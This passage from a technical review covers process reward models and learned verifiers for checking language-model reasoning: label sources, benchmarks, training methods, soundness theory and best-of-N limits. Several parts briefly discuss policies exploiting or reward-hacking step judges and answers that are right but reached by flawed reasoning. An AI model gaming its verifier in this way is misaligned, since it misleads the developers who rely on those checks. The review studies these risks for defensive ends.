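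Sampling continuations from every step takes a lot of computation. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) use binary search to find the first error. In a 16-step solution, they first sample continuations from step 8. If any of them reaches the right answer, they search the second half next, and otherwise the first half. This takes about 4 rounds of sampling instead of 16. They also reuse the sampled continuations as new solutions to search. Together, these changes produced 75 times as many labels for the same computation.

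The shortcut depends on the assumption that the completer doesn't recover from mistakes. If the error is in step 3 and one continuation from step 8 repairs it, the search moves to the wrong half. Even so, when Luo and colleagues used their PRM to weight votes among 64 Gemini Pro solutions, they got 69.4% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 67.2% for a plain majority vote and 67.6% with a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels.

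### Measuring the step judgments themselves

These results all count right answers, which tests a judge of steps only indirectly. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the judgments directly, using 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The judge has to name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Steps after the first error aren't scored, because it is unclear whether a valid deduction from a wrong number counts as correct.

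In one example, the task is to find the angle between 0° and 180° whose cosine equals that of 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then treats the cosines of an angle and 180° minus that angle as equal, when they have opposite signs. A judge gets credit only for identifying that step.

The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,a_{\text{error}}\,a_{\text{correct}}}{a_{\text{error}}+a_{\text{correct}}}$$

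Here $a_{\text{error}}$ is the share of faulty solutions in which the judge finds the first error, and $a_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of sound solutions it passes. A judge that passes everything scores 0.

Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise provided the reference labels. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if at least three of up to five annotators agreed on it, and discarded about 30% of solutions as a result. The discarded solutions may well be the hardest to judge, so the benchmark could be easier than real supervision.

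The labels also show how much an answer checker misses. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% had a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from 2024 models, and newer ones may reason more soundly, but the increase with difficulty is large. Such errors also make labels from sampled continuations less reliable, because that method counts every continuation with a right answer as evidence that the step was sound.

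### Comparing the sources of labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared the sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They started with sampled continuations and were disappointed with the results. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each of three sources: continuations, a 72-billion-parameter model that read each step, and OpenAI's human data. The comparison does not include FoVer's labels from formal solvers, which came later.

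| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Larger model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels judged steps best and used the least data. Best-of-8 reverses the ranking of the three models, but the differences are small, and a simple majority vote (66.2%) beat all three.

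Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions with right answers but flawed steps. Best-of-N counts these as successes, so a judge that correctly marks them down scores lower. They also found that four publicly available PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these models behaved much like ORMs.

The Omni-MATH results fit the 57% calculation above. The PRM trained on continuations passed only 54% of the sound solutions there, against 91% on GSM8K. The PRM trained on the larger model's verdicts passed 95% on Omni-MATH. The first PRM's pass rate was likely low on Omni-MATH because the completer often failed from correct steps in hard problems, which trained the PRM to give low scores to steps that merely looked difficult.

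The team's remedy, *consensus filtering*, keeps a solution for training only if the continuations and the larger model agree on where the first error is. This discarded about 60% of the data, and the resulting PRM was about as good at finding errors as one trained on all of the larger model's labels. With more data, the method produced a 7-billion-parameter PRM with an F1 of 73.5 and a 72-billion-parameter one with an F1 of 78.3. In best-of-8, the 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 69.3%, only slightly ahead of an ORM of the same size, which reached 68.9%.

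By this report's error rates, the 72-billion-parameter PRM is a decent supervisor on easy problems and a mediocre one on hard ones. On GSM8K, it passed 97.9% of sound solutions and located the first error in 78.7% of faulty ones. It still rejects a faulty solution when it points to the wrong step, so its false positive rate is at most 21.3% and its Youden's J is at least 0.77. On Omni-MATH, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 0.44. The PRM was weaker still on faulty solutions that reached the right answer, finding the error in 58% of them.

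The source of the labels also determines how to combine the scores. A PRM trained on continuations estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from each step. If that chance is 0.5 after each of three steps, multiplying the scores gives 0.125, even though the solution still has a 0.5 chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for such PRMs, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or model verdicts.

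Whether to use soft or hard labels is less settled. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between them before filtering their data, but hard labels did much better after filtering. Luo and colleagues, however, got 70.1% accuracy on individual steps with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones.

### Judges that reason before they score

The PRMs discussed so far output only a number, unlike generative verifiers. The simplest generative verifier is a general language model prompted to check a solution. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that the best prompted models beat the publicly available PRMs. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini had an F1 of 87.9, while the best of those PRMs had 42.1.

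However, prompted judges are erratic. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that changing a few words of the instruction shifted F1 by up to 3 or 4 points. Some judges solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution. Others got stuck in loops and ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. Accurate analyses mostly took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones clustered between 7,000 and 8,000.

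Khalifa and colleagues fixed most of this with very little training. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write analyses of solutions from OpenAI's dataset, kept 1,000 of reasonable length whose verdict on every step matched the human labels, and fine-tuned judges of several sizes on them. The resulting judges, called ThinkPRM, used about 8,000 step labels. ThinkPRM did better on ProcessBench than a PRM that had the same base model and 712,000 labels but wrote no analysis. Though trained only on mathematics, it also beat that PRM by 8 points at choosing answers to physics questions and by 4.5 points at choosing programs.

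Having ThinkPRM write an analysis has drawbacks. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them less useful for ranking. After it marks one step as wrong, it becomes more likely to mark the following steps as wrong. Each verdict also uses thousands of tokens.

### Step verdicts from outcome labels

ThinkPRM still needed human labels to filter its training data. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ReCode, did not use them in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, TIPS, the judge reads a solution and writes an analysis, a verdict on each step and a verdict on the outcome. GRPO training gives the judge a reward of 1 if the outcome verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step verdicts.

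The judge's step verdicts improve even though training rewards only its prediction of whether the final answer is correct, because checking the steps is a good way to predict that. For example, one solution claims that 0 raised to a huge positive power is 1, citing the rule that any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1. A judge that notices the swapped base and exponent will correctly predict that the answer is wrong. The training update then makes the judge's whole response more likely, including its step verdicts.

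Fan and colleagues support this with an information-theoretic bound. Let $D$ be the true outcome, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the judge's analysis, $R$ what the model represents before it writes anything, and $P_e$ its error rate on outcomes. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\; H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the analysis contains about the step labels. The right side is the judge's initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus the uncertainty due to its errors and the uncertainty that remains once the true step labels are known. With one bit of initial uncertainty, a 10% error rate and 0.1 bits remaining, the analysis must contain at least 0.43 bits about the step labels.

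This is a weaker result than it may appear. A judge that ignored the steps, solved the problem itself and compared the answers would also satisfy the bound, because knowing that a solution failed is already information about its steps. The experiments are the better evidence. After training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. These are some of the scores that Fan and colleagues reported in September 2026:

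| Judge | Training for the task | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | none | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| TIPS, 4B | outcome labels | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | none | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | none | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen's PRM, 72B | continuations and model verdicts | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | model analyses filtered by human labels | 65.3 | 52.9 | 59.1 |
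| Qwen PRM, 7B | human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The o1-mini figures date from 2024. Oddly, a small reasoning model from that year still leads, perhaps because the newer general models did little reasoning before answering. The table also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, so it probably understates what a prompted judge can now do.

TIPS depends on the written analysis. Fan and colleagues found that training raised a model's F1 by 13.9 points when it wrote an analysis, but by only 0.7 points when it output just the labels. The results also depend on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its judgments of individual steps improved only early in training and then got worse. It may have learned to predict failure without locating the error.

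The gains were smaller for judging the actions of an AI agent using tools. The same 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy at finding the first bad action rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, in which case no visible step is wrong.

ThinkPRM's results seem to contradict TIPS. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered analyses by outcome alone, they got a clearly worse judge than with step labels, despite having almost twice as many examples. But they used the outcome only to choose examples for the judge to imitate, whereas TIPS also makes the judge less likely to write analyses with wrong verdicts and keeps sampling new analyses as the judge improves. That may account for the difference, though nobody has compared the methods on the same base model. Step labels may also matter more for judges that don't write an analysis. *Learning Process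 Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which proposes another way to train step scores, concludes that step labels remain particularly important for ProcessBench.

Better step judgments again did little to improve answer selection. In best-of-8, the untrained reasoning model picked a correct answer 72.8% of the time and the TIPS version 73.3%, despite the 25-point difference in F1. Majority voting got 67.8%, and a perfect judge would have reached 78.1%.

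### Returning the criticism to the policy

A judge's written analysis can guide revision as well as produce a score. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026), a supervisor criticises the individual steps in words and the policy rewrites its solution, for up to four rounds. The method trains neither model. On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, accuracy was 8.5 to 12.1 points higher when the same supervisor criticised the steps than when it criticised only the final answer.

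The most striking result, a small GPT-5.4 model's rise from 26.7% to 90.0% on AIME 2025, is probably misleading. A majority vote among five of the model's answers, with no criticism, reached 88.9%. If five independent attempts are each right 26.7% of the time on average, at least one is right on at most 79% of problems, and a vote can't do better than that. The 26.7% therefore seems to understate what the model could do alone, which would explain most of the gain.

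Criticism can also lower a model's score. On the same competition, Nemotron-3-Super scored 90.2% by itself and at most 80.0% with criticism from GLM-5.1, a slightly stronger model. Chen finds that criticism helps more the stronger the supervisor is relative to the policy, and attributes the losses to over-correction of policies that were already strong. In programming, the openly available models scored lower with criticism than without it. Chen's explanation is that the decisive errors in code show up when it runs. All of these results come from single runs, and AIME has only 30 problems.

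### Penalising right answers with flawed steps

During reinforcement learning, a step judge can reduce the reward that an answer checker gives to correct answers with flawed reasoning. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, call such responses *flawed positives*. A 32-billion-parameter judge classified 20% to 40% of the correct answers from three models as flawed positives. When the team trained one of these models on answer rewards alone, accuracy rose but the share of flawed positives stayed at about 30%.

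That is less encouraging than Wen and colleagues' finding that reasoning improves during such training, although both results depend on language models as judges. Small judges in particular tend to be too strict, and Ding and colleagues saw them flag trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions.

They therefore trained their own 4-billion-parameter judge, using labels from the larger one. Its reward is 1 for correctly deciding whether the reasoning behind a right answer is flawed, and −1 for deciding wrongly. When it correctly reports a flaw, the reward is reduced by the distance between the step it named and the first error, divided by the number of steps. If the error is in step 4 of 10 and the judge names step 7, the reward is 0.7. This rewards finding the error more than just guessing that there is one.

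In training the policy, FAPO gives a sound right answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and a flawed positive $1-\lambda$. With the default $\lambda=1$, a flawed positive gets 0. Because GRPO's advantages are relative to the group, the same reward has different effects at different stages. Here are two groups of eight:

| Group | Advantage of sound answers | Of flawed positives | Of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
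| Early: 1 sound, 1 flawed, 6 wrong | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| Late: 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

Early in training, the update encourages flawed positives, because reaching the right answer at all is progress. It discourages them once sound answers outnumber wrong ones. Ding and colleagues wanted this switch because, in a preliminary run, treating flawed positives as failures from the start had improved the final result but slowed early learning. With FAPO, flawed positives became rarer during training, and accuracy on AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions was higher at nearly every checkpoint than with answer rewards alone.

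The design limits the damage from the judge's mistakes. A sound answer that the judge wrongly flags still gets a higher reward than a wrong answer, and a wrong answer gets −1 however the judge rates its reasoning. ReCode's reward for code is similar in that it depends first on the test results.

### DeepSeek's case against PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) lists PRMs among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, PRMs are open to reward hacking, and retraining them takes more computation and complicates the training. DeepSeek accepted that PRMs are useful for ranking answers and guiding a search, but judged that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was too small to justify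 the extra computation.

Later work has mostly answered the objection about labels, at least for mathematics. In early 2025, a developer had to choose between expensive human labels and noisy labels derived from continuations. By September 2026, 3,200 solutions with outcome labels were enough to train a small judge that outperformed every earlier trained PRM in the comparison. But those labels still depend on reference answers, so the method doesn't yet extend to tasks where nobody can check the outcome.

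Researchers have made less progress on defining a step. Luo and colleagues cut solutions into roughly 16 pieces without regard to meaning and still trained a useful PRM, so the boundaries may not matter much in short solutions. Long reasoning is harder to judge because a model may abandon a failed approach and start again. A judge that reports the first wrong step would reject such a solution even if the model had corrected the mistake. The weak results on agents' actions suggest a related difficulty, since a judge can't point to the location of a step that was left out.

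Exploitation remains the most serious objection. *VeriGate* treats it as a continuing problem, and high ProcessBench scores don't rule it out, because the benchmark's solutions come from models that were not trained to satisfy the judge. Ding and colleagues' results show that a step judge can improve large-scale training if an answer checker still determines most of the reward, but not that the judge could safely replace the checker.

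## What guarantees can a learned verifier give?

A ProcessBench score describes how a judge did on one set of solutions. Learning theory studies when a trained verifier will also judge unseen solutions correctly, including ones that a policy wrote in response to the verifier's earlier verdicts. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for this. The verifier reads a problem and a partial solution, then outputs yes or no depending on whether it judges the latest step correct given the earlier ones. It checks a whole solution by reading the first step, then the first two, and so on. The solution passes if every output is yes, and the first no marks the location of the error.

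A verifier is *sound* on a problem if it accepts no wrong solution, and *complete* if it accepts every correct one. Soundness corresponds to a false positive rate of zero, and completeness to a false negative rate of zero. But measuring a false positive rate of zero doesn't establish soundness, because the verifier might still accept a wrong solution that nobody tested.

*Stepwise soundness* is stronger, because the verifier must reject a wrong solution at its first wrong step. Take a puzzle with two unknowns, A and B, and three conditions: at least one of them is true, A implies B, and B implies A. The only solution is that both are true. Suppose the policy sets one unknown per step:

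| Step | Verifier that tests the conditions only at the end | Stepwise sound verifier |
|---|---|---|
| A is false | yes | no |
| B is true | no, because B implies A | already rejected |

The first verifier is sound because it rejects every wrong solution by the last step. It isn't stepwise sound, because it accepts the step "A is false", which no correct solution contains.

Stepwise soundness is a strong requirement. If there are only a few possible steps at each point, anyone with a stepwise sound verifier can solve the puzzle by proposing steps until the verifier accepts one, then doing the same for the next step. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves all large puzzles of this kind, although checking a finished solution is easy.

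### Solutions from a fixed source

In the weaker of the two settings that Balcan and colleagues study, every solution comes from the same fixed distribution, for example one policy answering random problems from one collection. Each training solution carries a label for its first wrong step. The developer has a set $H$ of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that candidate is wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of new solutions if the number of training solutions is at least

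$$m=\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

The proof starts with a single candidate whose error rate is above $\epsilon$. The probability that it makes no mistakes on $m$ examples is at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$. There are at most $|H|$ such candidates, so the probability that any of them makes no mistakes is at most $|H|(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is below $\delta$ for this value of $m$.

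For a 5% error rate and 99% confidence, 231 labelled solutions are enough with 1,000 candidates, and 369 are enough with a million. But real verifiers come from much larger families. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ possible configurations, so the formula would require about 1.6 trillion labelled solutions. PRMs learn something useful from a few hundred thousand, so the formula is better for comparing settings than for planning a dataset.

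The guarantee no longer holds once the policy responds to the verifier's feedback. If the verifier marks step 4 as wrong, the policy may rewrite that step and resubmit, and the new solution no longer comes from the distribution the verifier was trained on. Even without that shift, retrying raises the chance that a wrong solution is accepted. A verifier that accepts each wrong attempt with probability 5% will accept at least one of 20 wrong attempts with probability 64%, if its errors are independent.

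### When anyone may submit any solution

In the stronger setting, which Balcan and colleagues call trustable verification, the problems still come from a fixed distribution, but the verifier may be given any solution. On most problems, the verifier must reject every wrong solution.

This is no harder than the first setting if each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data lists them all. Any step that departs from the listed solutions then counts as wrong, so the developer can generate negative examples automatically. A verifier that accepts a wrong solution must accept the first step that departs from the listed ones, so testing these steps covers all wrong solutions. The formula for $m$ stays the same, but $\epsilon$ is now the share of problems on which the verifier makes any mistake.

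The method needs a finite set of possible steps. If a step is 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{100}$ possible steps, too many to test every departure. The method also counts any valid solution missing from the list as wrong.

Most mathematics problems have too many correct solutions to list. Balcan and colleagues therefore also consider training data with one random correct solution per problem and no wrong ones. An unfamiliar step is no longer evidence of an error, because it may belong to a correct solution that the data left out. Their algorithm keeps every candidate that accepts all the training solutions, and accepts a new solution only if all of these candidates do. It never accepts a wrong solution, because the perfect verifier is one of the voters. To accept at least a share $1-\eta$ of the correct solutions on all but a share $\epsilon$ of problems, it needs

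$$m=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta\,\epsilon}\left(|H|+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right)$$

The bound now depends on the number of candidates, $|H|$, rather than on its logarithm. No algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Suppose the set of all possible solutions is divided into $|H|$ groups, each candidate rejects exactly one group, and one candidate is right. Each correct training solution then rules out only the candidate that rejects its group. With a million candidates, a verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions still has a one-in-three chance of being unsound after 250,000 examples.

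Some families of verifiers can be learned from fewer examples than the worst case requires. Suppose there are $n$ possible axioms and one candidate verifier for each subset of them, for a total of $2^n$ candidates. A learner can collect the axioms that appear in correct proofs and reject any proof that uses another axiom. The number of examples it needs grows with $n$ rather than $2^n$.

### Allowing a few soundness mistakes

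Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, avoid the worst case by giving up perfect soundness during training. Their verifier learns *online*. It receives solutions one at a time, marks the first wrong step or accepts the solution, and then receives the correct verdict. The solutions can come from any source, including an opponent who adapts to the verifier's verdicts. Marking the error too late or missing it is a soundness mistake, and marking it too early is a completeness mistake.

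If soundness mistakes (accepting wrong reasoning) and completeness mistakes (rejecting correct reasoning) count equally, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so 1,000 candidates allow at most nine mistakes. A verifier that may never make a soundness mistake must reject whenever any remaining candidate rejects, and it can make up to 999 completeness mistakes before only one candidate is left.

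Between these extremes, the developer sets a budget of $k$ soundness mistakes. Balcan and colleagues define the *soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension* as the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on any deterministic learner that keeps to this budget. They prove that an algorithm achieves exactly this number. At each step, it compares how many more mistakes an opponent could force after a wrong yes and after a wrong no, and chooses the answer with the better worst case. For a finite set of candidates, the dimension is at most the largest $m$ that satisfies

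$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{m}{i}\le |H|$$

With 1,000 candidates, this gives:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 8 or more | 9 |

Allowing the first soundness mistake helps far more than allowing later ones, but the trade-off can differ greatly for particular families. Where the axiom example applies, perfect soundness requires no extra mistakes. At the other extreme, if exactly one of 1,000 possible steps is wrong, a perfectly sound learner may reject the 999 correct steps first, while a learner with a budget of one soundness mistake accepts every step until it reaches the wrong one, making one mistake in total. In one infinite family, the number of mistakes is unlimited until the budget reaches a threshold.

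A mixed case has 30 common steps, 10 of them wrong, and 1,000 rare steps, one of them wrong. The worst-case total is 1,019 mistakes with no budget, 21 with a budget of 1 to 10, and 11 with a larger budget. A budget of one therefore seems sensible unless a wrong acceptance is extremely harmful.

These results show how much a verifier would have to learn, but they don't provide a practical training method. The optimal algorithm has to recompute the dimension for subsets of the candidates at every step, and Balcan and colleagues leave efficient versions as an open problem.

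### Improving a weak policy

The mistake bounds carry over to a policy that uses the verifier while it writes. A policy is $\alpha$-good on a problem if, after any correct partial solution it has written, its next step is correct with probability at least $\alpha$. A policy with $\alpha=0.5$ might complete a ten-step solution correctly only $0.5^{10}$ of the time, or about 0.1%.

With a verifier, the policy can retry each step separately. It proposes candidates for a step until the verifier accepts one. If none passes within a set number of tries, the system answers "I don't know". For ten steps and $\alpha=0.5$, 14 tries per step are enough to keep the chance of running out of tries to at most 1%.

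A wrong yes can put an error into the solution, while a wrong no usually costs only another try. Let $M_s$ and $M_c$ be the bounds on soundness and completeness mistakes in online learning, $\gamma$ the share of problems on which the policy is $\alpha$-good, and $\epsilon$ an error level that the developer chooses. Balcan and colleagues prove that, with high probability over training,

$$\Pr[\text{wrong solution}]\le\epsilon_s \qquad \Pr[\text{“I don't know”}]\le(1-\gamma)+\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s+\delta$$

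$$\epsilon_s=\frac{\epsilon M_s}{M_s+M_c}\qquad \epsilon_c=\frac{\epsilon M_c}{M_s+M_c}$$

In the mixed case with a budget of one, $M_s=1$ and $M_c=20$. If $\epsilon=0.21$, $\gamma=0.95$ and $\delta=0.01$, the system gives a wrong solution on at most 1% of problems and abstains on at most 27%. A perfectly sound verifier would lower the rate of wrong solutions to zero. But keeping $\epsilon_c$ at 20% would then take about 50 times as many training problems, because the number needed grows roughly with $(M_s+M_c)/\epsilon$.

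The condition on the policy requires a "correct" step to make progress as well as be true, since a policy could otherwise fill a solution with true but useless remarks. The verifier can't help with a problem if the policy never proposes the key idea. The system also never undoes a step it has accepted. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that backtracking during sampling can limit how much a verifier's errors compound, but it assumes a verifier is available and leaves the difficulty of training one to later work.

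The verifier also has to train on solutions that its own verdicts helped to produce. Records of the policy working with a perfect verifier never show what the policy does after a wrong rejection, when it may propose a bad step that the verifier has never seen. Balcan and colleagues construct a case where a verifier trained only on such records must either reject correct steps at a substantial constant rate or accept wrong ones far more often than a verifier trained interactively. Most step-labelled datasets are fixed records of this general kind. Lightman and colleagues' data is a partial exception, because they chose solutions that had fooled their latest PRM.

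### Which assumptions does real training break?

Both the trustable setting and the result on weak policies assume that new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems, but developers often use verifiers on harder problems. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent, mostly open-ended olympiad problems. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions. Its balanced accuracy on individual steps was 55.8% (a Youden's J of 0.12), compared with 86.5% (a J of 0.73) for GPT-5. The weaker verifiers lost soundness because they marked nearly every step correct.

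*Hard2Verify* changed both the problems and the policies at once, so the drop can't be attributed to either one. Verifiers transfer to some extent. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites work in which weighted voting with PRMs trained on easy problems beat plain majority voting on harder problems by 8–10%. It also cites a mathematics PRM that transferred to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history.

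The assumption that some candidate is perfect is almost certainly false for a neural network judging ordinary prose. Without it, a developer in the fixed-distribution setting can still find a verifier almost as good as the best candidate, but the sample size scales with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$, which means 20 times as many examples at $\epsilon=5\%$. A unanimous vote no longer guarantees perfect soundness, because every voter may miss the same error.

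Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, used a practical version of that vote. One language model reviewed each solution to a university-level exercise eight times, and a single objection was enough to reject it. Mathematicians then checked 600 of the solutions without seeing the verdicts. After weighting for how the sample was drawn, 8.7% of the accepted solutions had a substantive error and 18.1% of the rejected ones were acceptable, which implies a false positive rate of about 7% and a false negative rate of about 21%. Requiring unanimity therefore reduced completeness considerably without achieving soundness. Most lone objections were mistaken, since the solution was acceptable in 68% of the cases where exactly one of the eight reviews objected.

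Step labels are the weakest point, because the theory requires the exact location of the first error. In the same study, a second annotator checked 180 of the solutions, and the two annotators agreed on whether a solution was acceptable 89.4% of the time. When both rejected a solution, they named the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time and were within one step of each other 76.9% of the time. A learner that discards every candidate contradicting a label could easily discard the best one.

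Labels from sampled continuations depend on the completer's ability as well as on the step. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared these labels with ProcessBench's human labels. The sampled labels tended to place the first error too early on questions the completer rarely solved, and often placed it too late when the completer was strong. Labels that come too early train a verifier to reject correct steps, which are completeness mistakes, while late ones train it to accept incorrect steps, which are soundness mistakes.

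Part of this error can be corrected. *SCAN* divides the completer's success rate from a given step by its success rate on the whole question. If the completer solves a question 40% of the time and succeeds 30% of the time from a particular step, that step gets a label of 0.75 rather than 0.3. *SCAN* applies these soft labels only to steps close to the predicted error, and selects questions that the completer usually solves. The full method raised a PRM's ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1.

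Expert labels would be closer to what the theory requires, but online learning needs them for whatever steps the policy proposes. *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours of human work, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, labelling all 140 proposals that the ten-step example allows for one problem would take about 37 hours.

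## How far can an imperfect supervisor pick the right answer?

Labels of that quality are too expensive for most projects, so developers pick answers with verifiers that make mistakes. As *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) points out, selection is limited to candidates the policy has already written, so its accuracy can't exceed coverage, the probability that at least one candidate is correct. Coverage keeps rising with more samples, but selection accuracy usually levels off much earlier when the verifier is imperfect.

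### The success formula

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that false positives cap accuracy no matter how many samples are drawn. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for any number of samples.

Suppose each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability $t$ (its recall) and a wrong one with probability $f$ (its false positive rate). The system draws $N$ samples and submits one chosen at random from those the verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects every sample, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

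A sample is both correct and accepted with probability $a=tp$, and both wrong and accepted with probability $f(1-p)$. The verifier therefore accepts a sample with probability $s=a+f(1-p)$, and it accepts at least one of $N$ with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. Whichever accepted sample the system submits, it is correct with probability $a/s$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\Pr[\text{success}]=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

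A verifier with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the policy gets a problem right 20% of the time, 18% of its answers are correct and accepted ($a=0.18$) and 8% are wrong and accepted. Then $s=0.18+0.08=0.26$, and 69% of the accepted answers are correct ($a/s=0.69$). On a harder problem, with $p=0.02$, $a=0.018$ and $s=0.116$, so 16% of the accepted answers are correct ($a/s=0.16$).

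| Samples | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Success, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.02 | Success, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 49% | 41% | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | over 99% | 69% | 87% | 16% |

More samples make the system more likely to submit an answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be right. The probability that a submitted answer is right is $a/s$, the verifier's precision on this problem, so the success rate can't exceed $a/s$ however many samples are drawn. As with the HIV test described earlier, precision falls when correct answers are rarer. The same verifier can therefore be useful on easy problems and nearly useless on hard ones, where a developer most wants extra samples to help.

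In terms of odds, the ceiling is

$$\frac{\text{ceiling}}{1-\text{ceiling}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

With many samples, a verifier's usefulness depends on the ratio $t/f$ rather than on Youden's J. A stricter verifier with $t=0.81$ and $f=0.01$ has the same J of 0.8 as the one in the table, but its ceiling on the harder problem is 62% instead of 16%. It rejects more correct answers, but the policy can sample again to replace them. A 90% ceiling on that problem would require a $t/f$ of 441, so a verifier with 90% recall could accept only about one wrong answer in 500. Kang and colleagues, whose code check worked by eliminating wrong solutions, prove for a toy problem with two equally likely answers that rejecting more wrong answers always raises best-of-N accuracy.

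With few samples, false negatives matter more. At $N=1$ the success rate is $tp$, which is lower than the policy's own accuracy, because the system has no other answer to submit when the verifier rejects a correct one. Iyengar found this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Submitting an AI agent's single patch unchecked resolved 32.5% of the issues, while submitting it only if a language-model verifier scored it at least 0.5 resolved 25.1%.

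### Coverage and selection in practice

The best-known measurement of the gap is in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), for which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues sampled 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried selecting answers by majority vote, with a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model. Of these methods, the one that improved most over the same range went from 40.50% to 41.41%. In Iyengar's calculation from the same data, the majority vote levels off near 43%.

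A majority vote levels off for a different reason than a verifier does. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that the vote's limit depends on whether the policy's most common answer is correct. If 20% of the samples give the right answer and 30% share the same wrong one, more samples make the vote more likely to return the wrong answer. The verifier in the table would reach 69% accuracy on that problem.

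Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions in which the same model had reached the right answer. Over 90% had valid reasoning, including most of those on problems the model rarely solved, so there was sound reasoning for a better verifier to recognise.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) directly measured the effect of verifier errors by adding them to a perfect verifier. A small model wrote 32 answers to each GSM8K test question, and the verifier selected one.

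| Method of selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 20.9% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
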